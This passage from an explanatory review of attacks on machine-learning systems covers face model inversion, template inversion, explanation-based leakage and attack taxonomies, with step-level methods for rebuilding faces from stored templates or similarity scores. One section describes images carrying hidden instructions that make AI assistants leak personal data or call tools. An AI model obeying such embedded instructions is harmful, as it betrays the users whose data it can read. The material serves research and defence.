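Three months after the July study, the same team asked whether defences had looked effective only because the standard attack was failing. Smith and colleagues compared 13 kinds of training: nine inversion defences (including anti-adversarial training), adversarial training at two strengths, a common technique named Mixup, and no defence. They ran standard PPA and their two versions with new losses and larger steps, and recorded the most successful. These are the results for one architecture on FaceScrub:

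| Training | Attack accuracy, standard PPA | Attack accuracy, most successful version |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 82.3% | 96.9% |
| BiDO | 75.4% | 87.6% |
| MID | 39.1% | 59.0% |
| TL-DMI | 15.1% | 45.9% |
| Trap-MID | 40.1% | 87.3% |
| NegLS | 10.5% | 69.2% |
| Mixup | 48.8% | 90.6% |
| Anti-adversarial training | 5.8% | 5.8% |

NegLS had seemed one of the best defences. Its gradients had always outlined a face, but standard PPA could not make good use of them. One of the new losses, which sets an impossible target for the scores, uses the same negative smoothing as NegLS. Many defences against adversarial images had failed in a similar way once researchers adapted their attacks.

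The improvement varied. On CelebA, attack accuracy against NegLS rose only from 34.0% to 35.9%. The new versions were general-purpose attacks, and an attack designed for a particular defence might do better.

### High confidence in strangers

*Confidently Wrong* (November 2026) offers another explanation for why standard PPA stalls. Zhang and colleagues tested networks on the faces of people who were not in the training data and recorded the highest confidence score for each picture. The average was 0.42 for an undefended network, 0.60 for BiDO, 0.88 for MIDRE (a defence that erases random parts of the training pictures) and 0.90 for NegLS.

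PPA's search begins with strangers' faces, so if the network already labels one of them employee 212 with near certainty, the search has little left to improve and stops far from the real face. The researchers trained eight versions of each defence at different settings. The versions that classified strangers' faces more confidently leaked less, with correlations from −0.91 to −0.96.

They also changed the confidence directly by adjusting the temperature, the constant that flattens the scores in distillation. This adjustment doesn't change a network's top answer. As they raised the temperature of a defended network from 4 to 35, its average confidence in strangers fell from 0.90 to 0.37 and attack accuracy rose from 29% to 84%. An attacker who has the weights could raise the temperature too, so this part of the protection is easy to remove.

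However, the experiment may not confirm the whole explanation. PPA's usual loss rescales the raw scores, so dividing them by a constant does not affect the search itself. If the researchers kept that loss, the temperature affected only how PPA chose its starting faces and final pictures.

High confidence on strangers' faces is a serious flaw in a network that controls a door. If the company sets the threshold so that 95% of employees get in, the undefended network in this study would accept 19% of strangers. NegLS would protect the employees' photographs, but the network trained with it would accept 98% of strangers.

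Zhang and colleagues recommend Mixup instead. It trains a network on blends of two pictures, with their labels blended in the same proportion, so a picture that is 70% employee 7 and 30% employee 212 should get scores of 0.7 and 0.3. On FaceScrub, Mixup reduced attack accuracy from 85.9% to 10.9% and average confidence in strangers to 0.27. It also reduced robustness much less than anti-adversarial training did. With changes of up to 0.0005, robust accuracy fell from 84.7% to 75.6% under Mixup and to zero under anti-adversarial training.

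If this protection were real, a network could resist inversion without becoming much easier to fool. But the study used attacks only with their standard settings, and Smith and colleagues had reached 90.6% against their own Mixup network by changing the loss and step size. The two networks may have used different amounts of blending, so this result does not directly refute the 10.9% figure, but it does make that figure a poor estimate of what a determined attacker could recover. Running the improved attack on the networks of Zhang and colleagues would settle whether the protection is real.

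### Reconstructions that fool the judge

All these attack accuracies depend on a separate classifier that decides whether a reconstruction shows the right person. Classifiers trained on the same people can share non-robust features, so a picture that deceives the target may deceive the judge as well. Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation*, call such a picture a false positive and point out that it meets the definition of a Type I adversarial example:

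*T*(*x̂*) = *y*, although a perfect judge would not recognise *x̂* as person *y*.

Here *T* is the target network and *x̂* is the reconstruction. The more familiar Type II example is the reverse, a picture that still looks like the right person but gets a different label.

To find false positives, Ho and colleagues showed Gemini 2.0, a model that processes both images and text, each reconstruction beside four real photographs of the target and asked whether they showed the same person. When real photographs replaced the reconstructions, Gemini answered yes for 94% of matching pairs and 4% of non-matching ones. They re-examined 27 combinations of attack, network and data. For PPA on one FaceScrub network, attack accuracy was 86.8% with the usual classifier and 30.3% with Gemini. Accuracy measured with Gemini was below 80% for all 27 combinations, although the reported accuracy for several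 was above 90%.

When reconstructions from a similar network did not show the right person, the usual classifier still accepted 89% of them. It accepted less than 1% of random strangers' photographs assigned to the same people. The researchers conclude that many of the false positives contain adversarial features. The comparison is suggestive, but a reconstruction that captures part of someone's face would also fool a classifier more often than a random stranger's photograph would.

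The human judgements support the direction of the result more firmly than its size. Four people judged each of 300 reconstructions, and the researchers kept the 215 on which at least three agreed. The usual classifier had a false-positive rate of 43.7% against those judgements, compared with 15.1% for Gemini. Leaving out the disputed reconstructions probably made both look better than they would on difficult cases.

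Changing the evaluation model can also change which defence looks best. TL-DMI cut attack accuracy from 84.7% to 34.2% when measured by the usual classifier, but only from 28.7% to 25.1% when measured by Gemini. Ho and colleagues suggest that a network trained with TL-DMI shares fewer features with the classifier, so its false positives transfer less often. Much of the defence's apparent benefit may therefore come from fewer false positives. This matters for the July regression too, because its attack accuracies came from the same kind of classifier.

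Anti-adversarial training has some support from a different measure, the average distance between the reconstructions and the target's photographs. In tests by Smith and colleagues, this distance was 1.225 for the anti-adversarially trained network, nearly as large as for the network trained on shuffled labels.

### Does robustness predict leakage?

Smith and colleagues addressed the judging problem by adversarially training a second evaluation classifier so that it would rely more on visible features. They gave both classifiers the same images, made with standard PPA.

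| Network attacked | Ordinary classifier | Robust classifier |
|---|---|---|
| FaceScrub, no defence | 82.3% | 46.3% |
| FaceScrub, stronger adversarial training | 43.0% | 90.1% |
| CelebA, no defence | 45.9% | 51.8% |
| CelebA, stronger adversarial training | 26.6% | 73.4% |

Scores from the ordinary classifier suggested that adversarial training protected people's faces, contrary to what Mejia and colleagues had found. Scores from the robust classifier suggested the opposite, but it may give higher scores to images from networks trained in the same way as itself, and Smith and colleagues do not treat either classifier as the truth. The distance to real photographs does not settle the question, because on both datasets the weaker form of adversarial training brought reconstructions slightly closer to the target than no defence did, while the stronger form left them slightly further away.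 The obvious next step would be to have people judge the reconstructions.

The choice of judge also affects how well robustness predicts leakage. When Smith and colleagues applied the July formula to a broader set of networks, its pseudo-*R*² fell from 0.952 to 0.317. Adversarially trained networks leaked much less than the formula predicted, and so did those with NegLS. The researchers then estimated the formula again, using only new networks with no defence, MID, BiDO or TL-DMI, and tested it on networks trained in other ways:

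| Attack | Judge | Pseudo-*R*² on the other networks |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Ordinary classifier | 0.598 |
| Most successful version | Ordinary classifier | 0.655 |
| Standard | Robust classifier | 0.701 |
| Most successful version | Robust classifier | 0.740 |

About two-thirds of the improvement from 0.317 to 0.740 therefore comes from re-estimating the formula, not from better attacks and a better judge. The remaining third still supports the idea that weak attacks and an unsuitable judge had hidden part of the relationship. These tests left out anti-adversarial training, which reduces robustness on purpose.

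The evidence linking robustness to leakage is correlational, except for the randomised test of anti-adversarial training. Nearly all of it also comes from white-box attacks using two sets of celebrity photographs and a few related architectures. The link might not hold for an attacker who sees only the predicted names, or for networks that process something other than faces.

### What this means for the door

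The measured loss of robustness from anti-adversarial training is easy to overstate, though the method seems poorly suited to a door system that has to resist deception. An 8-bit image file cannot record a change of 0.0025, which is about two-thirds of one step between neighbouring pixel values. At 8/255, a limit that matters for real image files, the undefended network had a robust accuracy of 0%, so a company that switched from an ordinary network would lose little by that measure. It might still lose resistance to attacks that the tests did not cover, such as patterned glasses or attacks prepared on a substitute model.

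A company might use adversarial training to stop people from fooling its face recognition system with patterned glasses. If the resulting robust classifier is also a better guide for model inversion, anyone who obtains its parameters could reconstruct employees' faces more clearly, so the company would have more reason to protect those parameters.

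## Attacks that fit more than one class

Face template inversion combines reconstructing a face with fooling a recognition system. An attacker obtains the numbers that the system stores about a person, turns them into a picture of that person's face and uses the picture to get past the system. *CLIP-FTI* (Dai, Shen and colleagues, 2025) points out that this undermines both privacy and security.

### Faces rebuilt from stored templates

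Suppose the company replaced its door network with a system that stores an embedding of each employee, usually called a template. A network *E* would turn employee 212's enrolment photograph into a list *t\** of, say, 512 numbers. When someone stood at the door, the system would compute the template of the new picture *x* and open if the two were similar enough:

cos(*E*(*x*), *t\**) ≥ *τ*,

where *τ* is the threshold. EU and Chinese data rules encourage operators to store templates instead of photographs. But an attacker who steals a template can train a network to reverse the process. Shen, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *LBFTI*, do so as follows:

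1. The attacker collects public photographs of faces. The researchers used a set of 70,000.
2. The attacker sends them to *E* and records the template of each.
3. On these pairs, the attacker trains an inverter *G*, which turns a template back into a picture.
4. The attacker gives *G* the stolen template and submits the resulting picture to the recognition system.

The training penalises differences in pixels, in visible features and in the templates themselves. The penalty for the templates is

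*L* = (1/*d*) Σᵢ (*tᵢ* − *t̂ᵢ*)², with *t̂* = *E*(*G*(*t*)),

where *d* is the number of entries. The inverter draws the eyebrows, eyes, nose, mouth and skin separately before combining them with the background, which keeps small features sharp.

The table gives the share of reconstructions that passed at thresholds accepting one stranger in 1,000. All the templates came from ArcFace, a widely used recognition network. LFW and AgeDB are public photo collections, and AgeDB includes pictures of the same people at very different ages.

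| System that checks the picture | LFW, same photograph | LFW, another photograph of the person | AgeDB, another photograph of the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | 99.92% | 95.09% | 32.99% |
| ElasticFace | 99.37% | 94.08% | 24.88% |
| MagFace | 98.26% | 89.45% | 24.23% |
| FaceNet | 80.65% | 59.54% | 14.33% |
| AdaFace | 85.95% | 74.82% | 8.32% |
| SphereFace | 96.61% | 85.37% | 25.55% |
| CurricularFace | 97.79% | 90.94% | 22.47% |

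A second organisation would probably have enrolled a different photograph of employee 212, so the last two columns better show whether a picture made for one system passes another. Such pictures often pass on LFW and usually fail on AgeDB. A genuine photograph taken decades earlier might also fail, so the low AgeDB figures partly reflect a harder task.

These rates may also overstate what a realistic attacker could achieve. Shen, Gan and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot get gradients from *E*, but minimising the template penalty normally requires a gradient through *E*. They list ArcFace as the source of both the templates and the loss.

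*Realistic Face Reconstruction from Facial Embeddings via Diffusion Models* (Han, Li and Denzler, 2026) avoids this problem by training a small network to translate the target's templates into templates that a public face generator accepts. This requires only the target's outputs. Faces made from one network's templates passed four other systems in 65.7% to 99.2% of cases, although these systems used looser thresholds that accept one stranger in 100. Without the translation step, the average was 7.5%.

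Han and colleagues also attacked four recognition networks that hide the visual content of face images to protect privacy, and still succeeded between 67.6% and 84.4% of the time on average. Scrambling the template itself helped more, but unevenly. With the SlerpFace method, success fell to at most 15.4% on three of the four checking systems but stayed at 79.4% on MobileFace, a small network for phones.

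All these results concern image files. Dai and colleagues assume for simplicity that the attacker can submit the reconstruction directly as a query. An attacker at the door would have to print the face or show it on a screen, and a liveness check might reject it.

### Why pictures transfer and inverters don't

A face image reconstructed from one recognition system's template can fool another system, but an inverter trained on one system's templates almost never works on another's templates. Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested this in *GMoE-FTI*, using thresholds that accept one stranger in 100. An inverter trained on ArcFace templates succeeded in 99.98% of cases on ArcFace templates and 0.94% on AdaFace templates, no better than a random stranger would do.

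This is because the individual numbers in a template have no shared meaning. If one network outputs *t* and another outputs *Rt*, where *R* is a rotation, then

(*Rt*) · (*Rt′*) = *t* · *t′*.

The two networks give every pair of faces the same similarity and make the same decisions, but an inverter for *t* would reconstruct the wrong face from *Rt*. A picture avoids this problem because each system computes its own template from it.

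An attacker may not know which system produced a stolen template. Shen, Xia and colleagues therefore trained five inverters on different types of template, along with a classifier that sets the weight of each inverter. On AdaFace templates, which were not in the training data, the combination succeeded 47.3% of the time against the original photograph and 21.2% of the time against other photographs of the same person.

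Because similarities carry over between networks better than coordinates do, an attacker can also work without a stolen template. Kim, Paik and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking High Confidence*, submit 100 chosen faces to a service and record how similar it finds each one to the enrolled person. They know these faces' templates in a public recognition network. If the templates are the rows of a matrix *A* and the similarities form a list *s*, the person's template *y* in the public network approximately satisfies

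*A y* = *s*.

If templates had only two numbers, probe faces at (1, 0) and (0, 1) with similarities of 0.6 and 0.8 would give *y* = (0.6, 0.8). With 512 numbers and 100 queries, the attacker recovers only part of *y*, so the choice of faces matters. Kim and colleagues choose faces that cover the directions in which people's templates vary most, correct for differences between the two networks, and then apply an inverter for the public network.

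On LFW, the new attack's pictures passed Amazon's Rekognition service in 92.8% of cases at a confidence threshold of 99, the level Amazon recommends for law enforcement. An earlier attack with the same number of queries had reached 13.9% at a threshold of 90. Encrypting the stored templates would not prevent this attack, because the attacker never needs to read them.

### How to classify template inversion

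The asset in template inversion is employee 212's template and the appearance it encodes. The attacker reconstructs a face from either a stolen template or similarity scores and uses it to enter. This violates the employee's privacy and removes the lock's protection for everyone who relies on it.

The attack belongs with model inversion when classified by asset, but with attacks on visual systems when classified by final goal or kind of data. Its method includes a step from each class. Access and stage don't distinguish the classes here, since both include black-box attacks on finished networks.

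Neither class fits perfectly. Model inversion in the strict sense recovers information about training data, but *E* may never have been trained on photographs of employee 212. The reconstruction may not be an adversarial example either. If it looks like employee 212, the network has recognised the face correctly, as it would with a photograph held up to the camera.

Shen, Gan and colleagues say that earlier methods often produced faces that the recognition system accepted but that looked different to people. Such a picture is an adversarial example, so two reconstructions from the same template can belong to different classes of attack. In a survey of their own reconstructions, 156 people matched each face to one of four photographs and were right 91.8% of the time. The three wrong photographs were chosen at random, which made the task easier than telling similar faces apart, but the result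 suggests that many of the reconstructions were real likenesses.

*Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks* (2026) describes a related attack, which uses a set of faces that together match as many people's templates as possible, for an attacker who has 5 to 30 attempts. This attacker also wants to impersonate someone, but doesn't start from anyone's template or expose a particular person, so the attack is easier to place in the visual class.

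### Attacks through explanations

Some services explain their answers, for example with a heat map, which marks the pixels that most affected a score, or a counterfactual, which is a similar input that would have received a different answer. *SoK: Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) reviews 25 studies that use such explanations in attacks. Thirteen concern extraction, nine membership inference and four inversion or attribute inference, with one study counted twice.

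Explanations help extraction because they contain more information about the model than a label does. For a model with the score *w* · *x* + *b*, the input gradient is *w*, so a heat map of raw gradients reveals every weight in one query. Oksuz and colleagues cite an experiment by Milli and co-authors in which copying a digit classifier to 95% accuracy took 10 gradient queries, compared with 1,000 label queries.

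The same kind of output can expose a person. A Shapley value states how much one feature contributed to a prediction. For a linear model with independent features, it is

*φᵢ* = *wᵢ* (*xᵢ* − *mᵢ*),

where *mᵢ* is the feature's average. If age has a weight of 2, the average age is 40 and the explanation gives age a contribution of −20, the person is 30. Someone who obtains a customer's explanation report and knows the model can therefore work out what the customer entered. Commercial services usually return approximate values, which makes recovery less exact.

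Attacks that use a model's explanations may target the model, its training data or a customer's input. The attacker may get the explanation from their own query or from a report that someone else received. Sorting these attacks by method puts them in one class, but sorting them by asset splits them among several. A heat map from the door network would concern images, but reading it isn't an attack on a visual system in the narrower sense, because it doesn't make the network give a wrong answer.

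Oksuz and colleagues accept that extraction, strictly speaking, targets a model's confidentiality and not an individual's privacy. They still class it as a privacy attack because researchers commonly study it alongside privacy attacks, explanations directly help attackers copy models, and a copy can enable later membership inference or inversion. Only the third reason is relevant to whether extraction is itself a privacy attack, and it applies only when the copy reveals something about a person.

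Their separation of training records from query records is more useful for classifying attacks. An explanation can leak a customer's input even if the model never trained on that input, just as a template can leak employee 212's face. Differentially private training would not protect the customer's input.

### Images that make an assistant disclose data

An image can also carry an instruction to an AI assistant that reads it. *Repeat-After-Me* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an image could make assistants reveal personal data or call a tool while the user was asking for something unrelated. The attacker controlled only the image and could query the model, but had no access to its internals. Against commercial models, the attack succeeded at least 47% of the time for tool calls and much more often for personal data.

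The asset here is information that the assistant can read during a conversation. *Walking the Embedding Space* (2026) uses the same route against the private collection of material that an assistant searches for answers. Classified by the attacker's goal or by the harm, this is a privacy attack, because both concern confidentiality. It is not model inversion, because the data need not have been in the model's training data. Classified by method or by kind of data, it is an attack on a visual system, and the disclosure is also an output that the attacker chose.

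Similar methods can serve different goals. *Leave My Images Alone* (2026) uses a similar technique to protect privacy. The owner of a photograph alters it so that an assistant refuses to answer when someone tries to extract private information from the image. A classification based only on method would put this defence in the same class as the theft of personal data.

*Walking the Embedding Space* points out that common filters against malicious instructions check a model's text input but ignore the pixels of any image that comes with it. A company that classified the attack only as a privacy breach might install such a filter and remain vulnerable to attacks through images.

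### Private facts in a copied model

A copy of a network may contain private facts from the target's training data. When the label-only attack LOKT inverted its substitutes for the target, a separate classifier often assigned the resulting pictures to the right person. The substitutes must therefore have learned something specific about many of the individuals from the target's answers.

There is a limit to what a copy can contain. Let *D* be the training data, *f* the target, *a* its answers and *f̂* the copy, and let *I* measure how much information one thing carries about another. If the attacker had no other source of information about *D*, then

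*I*(*D*; *f̂*) ≤ *I*(*D*; *a*) ≤ *I*(*D*; *f*).

A copy trained only on the target's answers can't contain more information about the target's training data than those answers did. But an attacker with full access to the copy may still extract more from it than from querying the target. If the company trained the target with differential privacy, the guarantee also covers the copy.

Oksuz and colleagues cite a study by Naretto and co-authors in which a simple model, built to explain a more complex one, leaked more about which records were in the training data than the original did. This is indirect evidence about stolen copies, because an owner who builds an explanatory model may use data that an outsider lacks. A more direct test would train two target models, one with a particular photograph and one without it, and copy both with the same queries. If an attacker could tell the copies apart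 using membership inference, information about that photograph would have passed into one of them.

This attack is extraction if attacks are sorted by the asset taken first, but it belongs with attacks on training data if they are sorted by the people exposed. A single entry for access can't describe it, because the attacker starts with black-box access to the target and ends with white-box access to the copy. Sorting by the kind of data doesn't settle the class either, because a copied text model could raise the same problem. The harm to individuals may also last longer than in an attack on the original, because the company can delete an employee's photographs and retrain its own network but cannot retrain a copy that someone else holds.

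### A tree or a label with several entries

One way to handle these overlaps is to sort every attack by its goal in a single tree. Another is to give each attack a label with one entry per criterion. The table gives this label for each of the four cases and shows where each would probably go in such a tree.

| Entry | Template inversion | Attack through explanations | Image that makes an assistant disclose data | Copy with private facts |
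|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asset | A stored template and the face it encodes | The model, training records or a customer's input | Data that the assistant can read | The model and personal data in it |
| Goal | Impersonate someone | Copy the model or learn private data | Learn private data | Obtain the model, and perhaps private data |
| Stage | In use | Usually in use | In use | In use |
| Access | A stolen template and queries, or similarity scores | An explanation from a query or a leaked report | Control of an image that the assistant reads | Queries to the target, then full access to the copy |
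| Method | Reconstruction, then impersonation | Solving for weights, training a copy or reconstruction | An instruction in an image | Extraction, then inference or inversion |
| Kind of data | Images | Mostly images and tables | Images and text | Any |
| Harm | Lost privacy and unauthorised entry | Lost trade secrets or lost privacy | Lost privacy | Lost trade secrets and lost privacy |
| Place in a tree | Integrity, by the final goal | Privacy | Privacy | Privacy |

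A tree gives short answers and simple counts but loses information about how an attack works. Three of the four cases fall under privacy, although the defences against them have little in common. The fourth falls under integrity, so its classification doesn't show that a face was leaked. Listing it under both goals would show the leak but count one incident twice in the totals.

The index of the NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues lists indirect prompt injection, which includes instructions hidden in images, under availability, integrity and privacy, with the same identification number each time. Model poisoning also appears in three places, but with a different number in each. A count based on these numbers would therefore include indirect prompt injection once and model poisoning three times.

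A label that preserves these distinctions is more complex. Four kinds of asset, three goals, four levels of access and four kinds of data already give 192 combinations. A register with a few hundred incidents would average only one or two per combination, too few to reveal a trend. Some fields would also stay blank, because a victim often knows what happened but not how the attacker did it.

A tree would therefore suit incident reporters, who usually know the harm first and need to file a report quickly. It should still let them record more than one harm. If the company reported a template inversion attack only as unauthorised entry, employee 212 might never learn that someone could reconstruct their face.

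The label would be more useful to defenders, especially its entries for access and method. If the attacker stole a template, the company should protect its database. If the attacker used similarity scores, as Kim and colleagues did, the company should stop returning them or limit the number of queries. A liveness check could help in both cases, but it would not undo the loss of privacy.

Researchers need a still more detailed label. Oksuz and colleagues describe each attack by its goal and asset, the attacker's knowledge of the model, the prediction output, the source of the explanation, any additional data and the query budget. They also recommend stating whether the person who sends the query, the person whose data is at risk and the attacker are the same. To measure what an explanation adds to an attack, an experiment has to change that entry and hold the others fixed:

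added leakage = success with the explanation − success without it.

For example, one membership inference attack that used heat maps was much stronger than older attacks, but a version without heat maps also improved on them substantially. Part of the gain therefore came from the new attack procedure. Labeling the attack only "explanation-based, black-box" would hide this.

An incident register could combine the two remedies by listing each attack under the attacker's goal and recording the other entries in optional fields. The NIST taxonomy already has most of what this requires, since its text also describes attacks by type of AI system, stage, and the attacker's capabilities and knowledge.
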